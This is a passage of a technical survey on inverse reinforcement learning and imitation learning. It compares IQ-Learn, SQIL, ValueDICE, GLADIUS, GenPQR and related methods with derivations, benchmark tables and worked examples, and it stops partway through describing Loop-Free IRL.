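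The second average in $J$ stands in for the starting-state term $(1-\gamma)\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]$. The obvious estimate averages $V$ over recorded starting states, but Garg and colleagues found that the network then overfits those few states. They use an identity that holds for the occupancy measure $\mu$ of any policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[V(s)-\gamma V(s')\big]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big].$$

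It follows from the same cancellation along a trajectory as before. The transitions can come from any policy, provided that the environment and starting distribution are the same. The online version draws half of them from the learner's past episodes and half from the demonstrations, so it requires interaction with the environment. The offline version uses only the demonstrations.

The identity requires weighting later transitions less, according to the discount factor. Sampling stored transitions uniformly from long episodes instead estimates a quantity close to $1-\gamma$ times the average value of all visited states. In effect, this treats every visited state as a possible starting state.

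In the offline version, the two next-state terms cancel, apart from the penalty. Since $Q-V$ is the log-probability of the action, the chi-squared objective becomes

$$\max_Q\;\mathbb{E}_{d^E}\big[\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)\big]-\frac{1}{4\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^E}\Big[\Big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V^*(s')\Big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is the objective of behavioural cloning. The dynamics enter only through the penalty, which favours Q-functions with small implied rewards, but they can still affect training. When Garg and colleagues trained on CartPole with one demonstration, training converged with $\gamma=0.99$. When they removed the dynamics by setting $\gamma$ to zero, training became unstable and the learner's return fell sharply.

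The squared term is biased when transitions are random, because the data usually contain only one next state for each state and action. Kang shows that an unbiased estimate based on a single next state becomes biased when squared. The bias is $\gamma^2$ times the variance of the next state's value. Suppose the next state in the earlier example has value 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its average is still 1. The squared reward for the first action should be $0.486^2=0.24$, but estimates from single samples average 1.05. More demonstrations don't remove this bias, which penalizes actions with uncertain outcomes even if their true reward is small.

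### Continuous actions bring back a policy update

If an action is a set of motor torques, $V^*$ is an integral over all possible torques, which usually has no formula. Drawing an action from the softmax distribution is also hard. Garg and colleagues therefore add a policy network and estimate the value of a state from its actions, as $Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

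1. Hold the policy fixed and change the Q-function to increase $\mathcal{J}(\pi,Q)$.
2. Hold the Q-function fixed and move the policy towards its softmax, using the policy update from Soft Actor-Critic.

This reintroduces the lag between two networks. In the two-action example, the correct value of the state is $\ln5=1.609$. A policy that still chose both actions equally often would give an estimate of 1.386, which is 0.223 too low. The implied reward of any action leading to that state would then be too high by $0.9\times0.223=0.20$.

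The lag is less dangerous here than in GAIL because the policy has a fixed target for each Q-function, the softmax. Each policy step reduces the policy's relative entropy from the softmax. An adversarial step instead follows the local gradient of the objective, which can point away from the softmax when the implied rewards are large. Garg and colleagues identify this problem in ValueDICE, an earlier method that also learns a Q-function but trains its policy adversarially. Their own convergence argument assumes enough steps and a policy class that can represent the softmax.

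### The 2021 experiments

Garg and colleagues tested the actor-critic version on simulated MuJoCo robots with one demonstration per task. DAC is an adversarial method designed to need fewer interactions than GAIL.

| Robot | GAIL | DAC | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,080 | 4,081 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
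| Walker | 4,014 | 4,108 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,438 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

IQ-Learn reached at least 92% of the expert's score on every robot. Its lead over GAIL on Humanoid is the most striking result, but that lead is due as much to GAIL's low score as to IQ-Learn's performance, so IQ-Learn's own score is better evidence of how well it works. With one demonstration, GAIL scored about 13 times as high on Humanoid in tests by Zeng and colleagues as it did in the IQ-Learn tests, and about twice as high in tests by Chen and colleagues.

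Garg and colleagues trained IQ-Learn to play Atari games from image input, using 20 demonstrations. It scored 19 on Pong (expert 21), 320 on Breakout (376), 807 on Space Invaders (823) and 3,025 on BeamRider (4,295). On Qbert, it beat the expert, averaging 12,940 against 11,496. It converged in about 300,000 steps, while GAIL and ValueDICE were still close to random play after a million. SQIL, a simpler method that gives a fixed reward of 1 to the expert's transitions and 0 to the learner's, also did much worse than IQ-Learn.

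Two smaller tests show the benefit of interacting with the environment. In the first, the expert's single demonstration never enters one of the three states, although a random transition can take the learner there. Behavioural cloning earned 54 out of 100 because it had no data for that state, whereas online IQ-Learn earned 100. In the second, Garg and colleagues moved the starting position in LunarLander, a simulated landing task, to a corner of the screen. Offline IQ-Learn typically flew out of the frame. After they extended the penalty to the learner's states, the online version learned to fly to the centre and land, with an average return of 250 from ten demonstrations.

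The evidence that IQ-Learn recovers good rewards is weaker. On Hopper, with ten demonstrations, the total learned reward of an episode had a correlation of 0.99 with the total true reward, compared with 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL. IQ-Learn's correlation was 0.92 on LunarLander, 0.86 on HalfCheetah and 0.67 on Pong. Correlation between episode totals is a weak test of a reward, because shaping terms largely cancel over an episode, and two rewards can give similar totals but differ at individual steps. Garg and colleagues also acknowledge that the learned rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which makes them hard to transfer.

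"IQ-Learn: Inverse soft-Q Learning for Imitation" measures the speedup over a nested loop directly only on a small grid world. There, IQ-Learn recovered rewards very similar to those of maximum entropy IRL and ran more than three times faster, because it skipped the backward pass that solves the forward problem. A grid this small is the easiest case for the nested loop, since a planner can sweep over every state with little computation.

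## Which reward the Q-function methods recover, and how well they imitate

IQ-Learn runs faster than a nested loop because every Q-function determines a reward for which it is optimal. But many Q-functions give the same policy, and we can't tell from the demonstrations which of their rewards is the expert's. Kang proves this using the objective without its regularizer, $\mathcal{J}_0(Q)$, which is the expert's average implied reward minus $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]$, where $V(s)$ is the soft value of state $s$.

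Now add a bounded function $c(s)$ to every Q-value in state $s$. The value $V(s)$ also rises by $c(s)$, the softmax policy stays the same, and the implied reward changes by

$$c(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,c(s').$$

These changes cancel along each trajectory when averaged over the expert's occupancy, leaving only $(1-\gamma)\mathbb{E}[c(s_0)]$. The starting-state term falls by the same amount, so $\mathcal{J}_0$ doesn't change. $\mathcal{J}_0$ is the expert's average of $Q-V$. Since $Q-V$ is the log-probability of the expert's actions, $\mathcal{J}_0$ is also the objective of behavioural cloning.

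The change in the reward is shaping with potential $-c$. Only the regularizer determines which shaped reward is recovered, and Kang points out that this selection isn't statistical evidence about the true reward. Economists usually identify the reward by assuming that the reward for one "anchor" action in each state is known, which the next section covers.

### How the dynamics enter the reward

The robot with a corridor and a dock shows what the regularizer does. Suppose the robot starts in the corridor and its true reward is 1 for each step it begins in the dock. If it acts noisily with a temperature of 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, it chooses the action that leads to the dock, or keeps it there, 71% of the time from either place. When the squared penalty on the expert's data is very weak, IQ-Learn returns the reward with the smallest average square of all those that explain this behaviour. The table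 compares this reward with the true one, and with the reward IQ-Learn would return if the door had jammed on half of the robot's attempts to enter the dock. Each row is shifted by a constant so that its first entry is zero.

| | corridor, stay | corridor, move | dock, stay | dock, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recovered from a working door | 0 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
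| Recovered from a jamming door | 0 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.17 |

Each recovered reward explains its own demonstrations perfectly, but both are wrong, and they differ from each other. The dynamics affect them through the expected value of the next state and how often the expert visits each state-action pair. The rewards also depend on where the demonstrations start. If the demonstrations with a working door had begun in the dock, the 0.42 would be 0.46.

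Swamy and colleagues raise this problem for demonstrations from several environments. They doubt that a Q-function method would give consistent estimates when the environments' dynamics differ, whereas an IRL method with an explicit reward can fit one reward to all the demonstrations.

The form in which IQ-Learn returns its reward causes a further problem. For a transition from $s$ to $s'$, that reward is $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$. Since $Q-V$ is the log-probability of the action, we can rewrite it as

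$$r(s,a,s')=\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma V(s').$$

The last two terms are shaping on the transition that actually occurs, so they don't affect the optimal policy under any dynamics. Training a new policy $\pi$ on this reward with an entropy bonus therefore maximizes the discounted sum of $\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. In each state, the average of this difference is minus the relative entropy between $\pi$ and $\pi_Q$, so it is largest when the two policies are equal. Retraining thus returns the old policy $\pi_Q$ exactly, whatever the new dynamics and whichever regularizer determined the reward.

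Averaging the reward over next states under the old dynamics gives an ordinary reward $r(s,a)$, which can transfer somewhat better. The next table shows what each reward predicts when a robot trained with a working door encounters one that jams.

| | Tries to enter the dock | Stays once in the dock |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour with the working door | 71% | 71% |
| True reward, jamming door | 66% | 79% |
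| Recovered reward, averaged over old next states | 69% | 75% |
| Recovered reward for each transition | 71% | 71% |

Under the true reward, the robot becomes less likely to leave the dock because getting back in has become harder. The averaged reward predicts less than half of each change, and the transition reward predicts no change.

### Lost predictions and failed transfer

Zeng and colleagues argue that IQ-Learn gives up accuracy in the reward to save computation, and that without an accurate reward one can't predict the expert's behaviour under new dynamics or use the reward to learn new tasks. They add that IQ-Learn's Q-function doesn't strictly satisfy the soft Bellman equation. However, every Q-function satisfies the equation exactly for the reward it implies. Errors appear when a separate policy network estimates $V$, or when one sampled next state replaces the average over next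 states. Their first criticism holds even without these errors, as the robot example shows.

Their transfer tests with two simulated ants agree with the algebra. IQ-Learn scored −1 with a transferred reward and −12 with transferred demonstrations, compared with 320 for training on the true reward. A reward that makes the first ant's policy optimal is of little use to an ant with different dynamics, although network errors may also have contributed to the low scores.

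However, the tests favoured methods that ignore actions. Zeng and colleagues gave their own method a state-only reward but report no separate result for the state-only variant of IQ-Learn. Garg and colleagues describe that variant, which replaces the expert's actions in the objective with the learner's own, so the best reward is the same for every action in a state. Kang explains that such a reward is unique up to a constant only if the dynamics allow no non-constant shaping term that depends on the state alone. The robot meets this condition because its two actions always lead to different places, so a state-only reward would have to be the true one plus a constant.

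Garg and colleagues tested the variant on imitation from states alone, not on transfer. With ten demonstrations, it scored 3,465 on Hopper, close to the expert's score, and 220 on LunarLander. With one, the scores fell to 2,507 and 20. For transfer, they suggest fitting an explicit reward model to the trained Q-function instead. This would give the reward a simpler form, but separating the true reward from its shaped versions would still require some assumption.

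### When the policy is all one needs

A natural reply to these criticisms is that an imitator may never use the reward. Swamy and colleagues note that economists and cognitive scientists often want to analyse the recovered reward, while machine learning researchers more commonly use IRL to imitate or forecast behaviour. All shaped rewards lead to the same policy in the environment where the expert acted, so choosing the wrong one does no harm there.

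One test by Garg and colleagues supports this reply. In a simulated reaching task, the target moves to a new position in every episode, but the dynamics stay the same. The expert averages about 990.

| Demonstrations | IQ-Learn without interaction | IQ-Learn with interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 271 |
| 5 | 120 | 485 |
| 10 | 211 | 545 |
| 20 | 325 | 735 |
| 50 | – | 926 |

IQ-Learn with interaction needed only five demonstrations to beat the scores that behavioural cloning (325) and GAIL (440) reached with 50. The learner generalized to new targets without a reward that would remain valid if the dynamics changed.

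The reply also answers part of another objection from Swamy and colleagues. They call it inefficient to learn a Q-function, which includes information about the dynamics, and then filter the dynamics out to get a reward. The filtering is unnecessary if the goal is a policy, because an agent can act on the Q-function directly. But if the goal is the reward, the subtraction that removes the dynamics magnifies errors. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, Q-values can reach about 100, so a 1% error in one of them can be as large as the largest reward.

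Forecasting what drivers will do on today's roads requires only a policy, but forecasting what they will do under a new road layout or toll requires the reward.

### Fixed labels and moving targets

SQIL uses fixed rewards instead of estimating them. It gives the expert's transitions a reward of 1 and the learner's a reward of 0, then runs soft Q-learning on a mixture of the two. The average reward for a state-action pair still changes during training, so this is not a single forward problem. If the mixture is equal, a pair that occurs in both sets has an average reward of $d^E/(d^E+d^\pi)$, which is also the output of GAIL's optimal discriminator. As in GAIL, the rewards therefore stop favouring any action once the learner matches the expert.

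Garg and colleagues argue that SQIL can become numerically unstable near the end of training, because the reward for a pair depends on which set the sample came from. In their experiments, SQIL matched IQ-Learn's perfect score on a three-state example but was not competitive on the simulated robots with one demonstration.

IQ-Learn becomes surprisingly similar to SQIL when its squared penalty covers the learner's data as well as the expert's. Completing the square in the reward terms of the objective gives

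$$\mathbb{E}_{d^E}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[r]-k\,\mathbb{E}_{d^E}[r^2]-k\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[r^2]=\frac1{2k}-k\,\mathbb{E}_{d^E}\Big[\Big(r-\frac1{2k}\Big)^2\Big]-k\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\Big[\Big(r+\frac1{2k}\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. The objective pulls the implied reward towards $1/(2k)$ on the expert's data and $-1/(2k)$ on the learner's. The best compromise for each pair is

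$$r=\frac1{2k}\cdot\frac{d^E-d^\pi}{d^E+d^\pi},$$

which never leaves the range between the two targets. With a penalty on the expert's data alone, the reward is $2\alpha(1-d^\pi/d^E)$, which has no lower limit. If the expert's share of an action is 1% and the learner's is 31%, that formula gives $-60\alpha$, while the bounded one gives 94% of the negative target.

LS-IQ builds on this bounded form. As *RIZE* describes it, LS-IQ uses fixed targets, such as +1 for the expert and −1 for the learner. It also explicitly regularizes the Q-function in absorbing states, which an agent never leaves, such as the state after a robot has fallen and the episode has ended. This matters because an implementation that gives the end of an episode a value of zero can favor failure. If every step has a reward of −1 and a fall ends the episode, the best policy is to fall at once.

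*RIZE* objects that fixed targets treat all tasks and state-action pairs alike. It learns two targets, one for the expert's data and one for the learner's, and moves each towards the average implied reward on that data. It also trains a network to predict the whole distribution of future returns, and uses the mean as the Q-value. The paper states that the implied rewards converge to a weighted average of the two targets, but this doesn't give a fixed bound, because the targets move too. By the algebra above, the objective pulls the expert's rewards to $1/(2k)$ above their target, and the target then rises towards them. The opposite pull on the learner's data balances this when the learner and the expert visit the same pairs, but if they share no pairs, nothing in these terms stops the two targets from drifting apart.

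### Density ratios and policy ratios

ValueDICE uses a Q-function to learn the logarithm of a density ratio. Its objective for a given policy is

$$\max_r\;-\log\mathbb{E}_{d^E}\big[e^{-r(s,a)}\big]-\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[r(s,a)].$$

The best $r$ is $\log(d^E/d^\pi)$, and the maximum is the relative entropy of the learner's occupancy from the expert's. Like GAIL's reward, this reward becomes uninformative once the learner matches the expert, because the ratio is then 1 everywhere.

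The logarithm outside the average biases gradients estimated from small batches. If $e^{-r}$ is 1 or 9 with equal probability, the logarithm of the average is $\ln5=1.61$, but estimates from single samples average only 1.10. Garg and colleagues derive a formula for the same divergence that avoids this bias because it has no outer logarithm. The two formulas performed similarly in their tests on LunarLander, so the bias may matter less in practice than ValueDICE's adversarial policy updates.

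Adversarial soft advantage fitting, which Barde and others published in 2020, learns a policy and no separate reward. It builds the discriminator from two policies, the learner's current policy $\pi$ and a trainable one $\tilde\pi$:

$$D(\tau)=\frac{\prod_t\tilde\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\prod_t\tilde\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+\prod_t\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel. The best discriminator has $\tilde\pi$ equal to the expert's policy, so training the discriminator produces the next policy without a reinforcement learning step. If the learner picks café A half the time, the best discriminator returns 0.62 there, and solving $\tilde\pi/(\tilde\pi+0.5)=0.62$ gives the diner's 80%. The logarithm of this policy is the soft advantage, $Q-V$, which is also the quantity that AIRL recovers. Deriving a reward from it requires further assumptions.

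With ten demonstrations per robot, Garg and colleagues obtained the following scores.

| Robot | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,345 | 3,322 | 3,399 | 3,529 | 3,533 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,701 | 4,280 | 4,840 | 5,154 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 3,730 | 4,417 | 4,384 | 5,212 | 5,274 |
| Ant | 2,272 | 3,997 | 4,507 | 4,683 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 2,057 | 372 | 2,001 | 5,288 | 5,313 |

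ValueDICE came within 6% of the expert on three robots, but did no better than behavioural cloning on Humanoid. In a separate run on HalfCheetah with one demonstration, ValueDICE began to overfit after about 100,000 updates, while IQ-Learn stayed near the expert's level.

### Do offline methods beat behavioural cloning?

ValueDICE can also train on demonstrations alone, but *Rethinking ValueDICE* (2022) showed that differences in network architecture and regularization can account for all of its improvement over a strong behavioural cloning baseline in that setting. That leaves none of the improvement to be explained by the correction for the learner's own state distribution, which was supposed to be ValueDICE's main benefit.

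The same question applies to offline IQ-Learn, whose objective is behavioural cloning plus a penalty on the implied reward. Any gain over plain cloning must come from the penalty. Garg and colleagues gave every method in their offline tests the same network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, so architecture can't explain their results. IQ-Learn matched the expert on Acrobot, a two-link swing-up task, with one demonstration and came close on CartPole. A fair test of whether the dynamics help would compare IQ-Learn with cloning under an equally well-tuned penalty. When Garg and colleagues set $\gamma$ to zero, performance on CartPole fell, which suggests that the dynamics help. But this change also turns the penalty on the implied reward into a penalty on the Q-value, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the dynamics.

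A related dispute concerns EDM, an offline method that fits an energy-based model to the states in the demonstrations. Garg and colleagues note that *A Critique of Strictly Batch Imitation Learning* (2021), by Swamy and others, questions parts of EDM's theory. Methods of this type warrant caution because they model the states the expert visited, and the learner's mistakes can take it to different ones.

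### How IQ-Learn performs in later tests

Zeng and colleagues couldn't reproduce IQ-Learn's original scores on Ant and Humanoid, so they copied those scores from the IQ-Learn paper. They found IQ-Learn's training unstable and suggest that an inaccurate approximation of the soft Q-function may be the cause. The table shows the results of their own runs, each with one demonstration, as a share of the expert's score.

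| Robot | IQ-Learn, tests by Garg and colleagues | IQ-Learn, tests by Zeng and colleagues | Best version of ML-IRL, tests by Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 100% | 83% | 87% |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 82% | 88% |
| Walker | 97% | 74% | 84% |

The two groups used different expert data, which may explain part of the gap. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, ML-IRL scored 4 to 10 percentage points higher than IQ-Learn, and its reward transferred better.

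In 2025, *RIZE* compared its own method with IQ-Learn, LS-IQ and SQIL on four robots, using three or ten demonstrations and five random seeds. IQ-Learn was the only competitive baseline. On Humanoid, however, it did not reach the expert's level even with ten demonstrations and the official code, although Garg and colleagues had reported 98% of the expert's score from one demonstration.

The results in *RIZE* warrant some caution. One of its main comparisons plots only the top 25% of episode returns, which leaves out a method's bad episodes. In the experiments with three demonstrations, the baselines used settings adapted from single-demonstration experiments, which may not suit them. The paper's method also combines adaptive targets with a new type of Q-function, so its lead over IQ-Learn doesn't show how much the targets contribute. An ablation on Ant gives better evidence of their contribution.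 Performance declined during training when only the expert's data or only the learner's data had an adaptive target.

Neither Zeng and colleagues nor *RIZE* could reproduce IQ-Learn's reported score on Humanoid. Each was promoting a competing method, so their exact rankings deserve less weight than this shared failure. IQ-Learn remains a strong baseline on the simpler robots, but its original Humanoid results are a poor guide for new users.

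## Estimating the expert's policy first and the reward afterwards

IQ-Learn fits the expert's policy and a reward together, because one Q-function determines both. Economists have separated the two tasks since 1993. They first estimate how often the expert takes each action in each state, which is a classification problem, and then solve a set of equations for the reward. The method needs no policy search, because the expert's policy is already optimal for that reward.

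### From action probabilities to rewards

Economists call the expert's action probabilities conditional choice probabilities. Under the softmax policy, $\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. The value $V(s)$ is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when we compare two actions:

$$\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log\pi(b\mid s)=Q(s,a)-Q(s,b).$$

Hotz and Miller introduced this inversion in 1993. If the diner picks café A 80% of the time and café B 20% of the time, the two Q-values differ by $\ln(0.8/0.2)=\ln4$. This difference includes whatever she expects to gain later from being in café A, but we can calculate it without solving a planning problem.

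The ratios leave the level of the Q-values in each state open, so one number per state remains free. An anchor action settles it. This is an action whose reward $g(s)$ the analyst already knows in every state, such as buying nothing, which economists often assume is worth zero. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that one anchor per state is enough to determine the whole reward, given the expert's policy, the transition rule and the discount factor. Kang derives the result by writing the soft Bellman equation for the anchor action $a_s$ alone and replacing $Q(s,a_s)$ with $V(s)+\log\pi(a_s\mid s)$:

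$$V(s)=g(s)-\log\pi(a_s\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_s)\,V(s').$$

The equation is linear in $V$ because it uses one action per state and contains no log-sum-exp. Once $V$ is known, Cao and colleagues' formula gives the reward of every other action.

In the example of the diner who chooses a café and then a dish, the anchors are café B and one plain dish in each café, all with reward 0. She orders the plain dish on 25% of her visits to café A and 50% of her visits to café B, so the cafés have values $-\ln0.25=\ln4$ and $-\ln0.5=\ln2$. Choosing café B is therefore worth $\ln2$. She chooses café A four times as often, so choosing it is worth $\ln4$ more, or $\ln8$. Subtracting café A's value leaves $\ln8-\ln4=\ln2$ as the reward for entering it. The reward for soup is $\ln3$, because she orders it three times as often as the plain dish. Both rewards match the nested loop's answer.

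Kang calls the anchor a normalization rather than a restriction because it doesn't rule out any behaviour. But a wrong value for the anchor still produces a wrong reward. Suppose the robot's true reward is 1 for each step it begins in the dock, and an analyst assumes that staying put earns zero reward in every state. The equations then return Reward B from the first section, which fits the robot's behaviour but can predict it wrongly once the door jams.

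### Cost and accuracy compared with the nested loop

The nested fixed-point algorithm solves the soft Bellman equation for every trial reward. The two-step method solves a single linear equation, with one action per state. With 10 actions and 200 reward updates, as in the earlier cost table, the two-step method takes about 2,000 times less arithmetic. A problem with eight state variables would take a little over two minutes instead of 3.2 days. The grid still grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so 12 variables would take 16 days.

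The analyst can use simulation instead of a grid. The analyst simulates an agent that starts from a given state and always takes the anchor action, then sums the discounted values of $g(s)-\log\pi(a_s\mid s)$ along its path. Kang points out that the simulated agent must not follow the expert's policy, because that would solve a different equation.

Kang concludes that the nested algorithm uses data efficiently but needs computation that grows exponentially with the number of state variables, while the two-step method needs little computation but exponentially more data to estimate the transition rule. This contrast is too simple, because the nested algorithm needs the same transition rule. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, list the same convergence rate for both methods, with errors that shrink as $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$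 observations.

The two-step method's particular weakness is its noisy first step. Suppose the data contain 10 visits to each of 100 states, and the expert takes a certain action 5% of the time. In about 60 of the states this action never appears, so its estimated log-probability there is minus infinity. A nested loop with a two-parameter reward would instead use all 1,000 observations to estimate two numbers. A classifier that shares information between similar states reduces the problem, as does a recursive version by Aguirregabiria and Mira, which recomputes the action probabilities from the fitted model and repeats the estimation.

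Su and Judd proposed a third route in 2012. Their constrained formulation treats the reward parameters and the Q-values as unknowns in one optimization problem:

$$\max_{\theta,\,Q}\;\sum_i\log\frac{\exp Q(s_i,a_i)}{\sum_a\exp Q(s_i,a)}\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(s,a)=r_\theta(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s',a').$$

A standard solver adjusts $\theta$ and $Q$ together, and the soft Bellman equation only has to hold at the end. The solution is the same likelihood maximum that the nested algorithm searches for, so the method loses no statistical efficiency. It also has no inner loop, so it avoids the errors that Dubé and colleagues found when that loop stops too early. The log-sum-exp makes the constraints nonlinear, although Kang and colleagues describe the problem as a linear program. With a million states and 10 actions, the solver handles 10 million Q-values and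 as many constraints, and it still needs the transition rule.

### Learning values from recorded transitions

Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019) solve the anchor equation without a transition rule. They use temporal-difference learning, which compares the estimated value of a state with that of the next state in the data. Their first method represents $V$ as a weighted sum of features and adjusts the weights slightly after each recorded anchor transition. Their second method holds the current estimate of $V$ fixed while computing a target for each transition, fits a new $V$ to the targets by regression, and repeats.

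Both can diverge, as an example from Kang shows. State 1 always leads to state 2, which leads back to itself. All rewards are zero, so the true values are too. The model assigns the value $\theta$ to state 1 and $2\theta$ to state 2, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. In state 1, the target is $0.99\times2\theta=1.98\theta$, which exceeds the estimate by $0.98\theta$. If 99% of the data come from state 1, the average correction is about $+0.97\theta$. With a step size of 0.1, $\theta$ grows by nearly 10% per update instead of shrinking to zero. Repeated regression also diverges, because each round multiplies $\theta$ by 1.94.

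The cause is a mismatch between the data and the equation. An agent that always took the anchor action would spend almost all its time in state 2, but the expert who generated the data also takes other actions and visits different states.

GLADIUS, the method of Kang and colleagues, minimizes a single loss instead of chasing its own estimates:

$$\mathbb{E}_{E}\Big[-\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)+\mathbf 1[a=a_s]\Big(g(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V_Q(s')-Q(s,a)\Big)^2\Big].$$

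Here $\pi_Q$ and $V_Q$ are the softmax policy and soft value defined by $Q$. The first term fits $Q$ to the expert's choices, and the second penalizes violations of the soft Bellman equation at the anchor action. On the states the expert can reach, only the true Q-function minimizes both terms.

Estimating the second term from recorded transitions introduces the same bias as in IQ-Learn's squared penalty, $\gamma^2$ times the variance of the next state's value. GLADIUS corrects this by training a second network, $\zeta(s,a)$, to predict the next state's value and subtracting $\gamma^2$ times its squared prediction error from the loss. This works because the variance is the smallest average squared error any prediction can achieve. In the earlier example, where the next state was worth 0 or 2 with equal probability, single samples gave an average squared reward of 1.05 instead of 0.24. The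 second network would learn to predict 1, with an average squared error of 1, and subtracting $0.9^2\times1=0.81$ gives the correct 0.24. The same network also makes it possible to compute the reward, $Q(s,a)-\gamma\zeta(s,a)$, without a model of the transitions.

Training alternates between the two networks. Kang and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true Q-function, up to sampling error, at a rate of $T^{-1/4}$ in the number of gradient steps $T$, so halving the optimization error can take 16 times as many steps. The proof uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient is zero only at a global minimum, and doesn't require a linear reward. On simulated versions of Rust's bus-engine problem, including one with a very large state space, they report that GLADIUS matches or beats existing methods. They recommend plain behavioural cloning to anyone who only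 wants to imitate the expert, since it skips the harder part of the problem.

### Classification followed by regression

Machine learning researchers derived similar methods from classification. Klein and colleagues first trained a classifier that scores each action by a weighted sum of the features the expert collects after taking it. As *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains, the weights that best classify the expert's actions also serve as the reward weights. Their later method, cascaded supervised IRL, trains an ordinary classifier and treats its scores as Q-values. For each recorded transition, it takes the score of the chosen action and subtracts the discounted score of the best action in the next state. It then fits a reward to these differences by regression. Without an anchor, the reward contains an arbitrary shaping term.

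The logarithm of the estimated policy is a reward that explains the expert's behavior. If $r=\log\pi$, the soft Bellman equation holds with $Q=\log\pi$ and a value of zero in every state, because the probabilities sum to 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that this reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. The anchor matters only for other questions, such as what the expert would do under new dynamics.

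*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) uses a reward of this kind to improve a cloned policy. The reward is proportional to the log-ratio between the cloned policy and a prior policy, and the learner starts from the cloned policy and trains on this reward with reinforcement learning. If the bonus for staying close to the prior matched the reward's scale, further training would leave the cloned policy unchanged. With a weaker bonus, the learner gains by returning to states where the two policies differ most. These are mainly the demonstrated states if the cloned policy reverts to the prior elsewhere. The method solves one forward problem from a good starting point, instead of a new one for every candidate reward.

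*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* also generalizes the anchor. Its method, GenPQR, lets the analyst choose any distribution $\mu(a\mid s)$ over actions and fix the average reward under it at $g(s)$. After estimating the policy $\hat\pi$ by classification, it solves

$$Q(s,a)=\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)-g(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')$$

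by repeated regression on the recorded transitions. The reward is $Q(s,a)$ minus its average under $\mu$, plus $g(s)$. This $Q$ is an auxiliary function, not the expert's soft Q-function. Putting all of $\mu$ on one action gives the anchor method. If the analyst instead sets the average reward in each state to zero, the diner's reward is 0.62 for café A and −0.62 for café B, and 0.55 for soup and −0.55 for the plain dish there. Her predicted behaviour is the same as before.

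The number of regressions needed depends on the discount factor. Each one multiplies the error from the starting guess by roughly $\gamma$, so reducing that error a hundredfold takes 44 regressions at $\gamma=0.9$ and 459 at $\gamma=0.99$, although each may need only a few gradient steps. The regressions can also diverge, for the same reason as those of Adusumilli and Eckardt. The paper's error bound therefore assumes that the data cover the states $\mu$ would visit, and the bound grows when the regression model can't represent the targets.

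GenPQR has the advantage of using transitions from all actions in its regressions. An earlier method, DeepPQR (Geng and colleagues, 2020), learns its value function only from transitions in which the expert took the anchor action. The next table compares the two on a simulated problem, with the same estimated policy and 100 random seeds.

| Trajectories | Share of anchor actions | Mean squared reward error, DeepPQR | Mean squared reward error, GenPQR |
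|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR also took about 30% less time. With 40 actions and only about 800 anchor transitions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. In a test with 20 actions, the researchers estimated the average reward in each state from a second dataset that recorded outcomes but not actions. With 5,000 such trajectories, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with an anchor. The anchor's true reward was zero in this simulated problem, so the tests don't show what happens when an analyst assumes the wrong value.

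### Loop-Free IRL

For continuous actions such as motor torques, a probability density replaces the classifier, and it can be hard to estimate. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* avoids this difficulty by using a diffusion policy, which produces an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. The policy learns the score $\nabla_a\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the direction in which a small change makes the action more typical of the expert. Since $V(s)$ doesn't depend on the action, the score equals the gradient of the soft Q-function with respect to the action (at a temperature of 1 and with a uniform reference policy). For example, if the expert's steering angle in some state follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the score at angle $a$ is $-a$, so $Q=-a^2/2$ plus an unknown constant.

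The method has three stages, and each trains on the frozen results of the one before:

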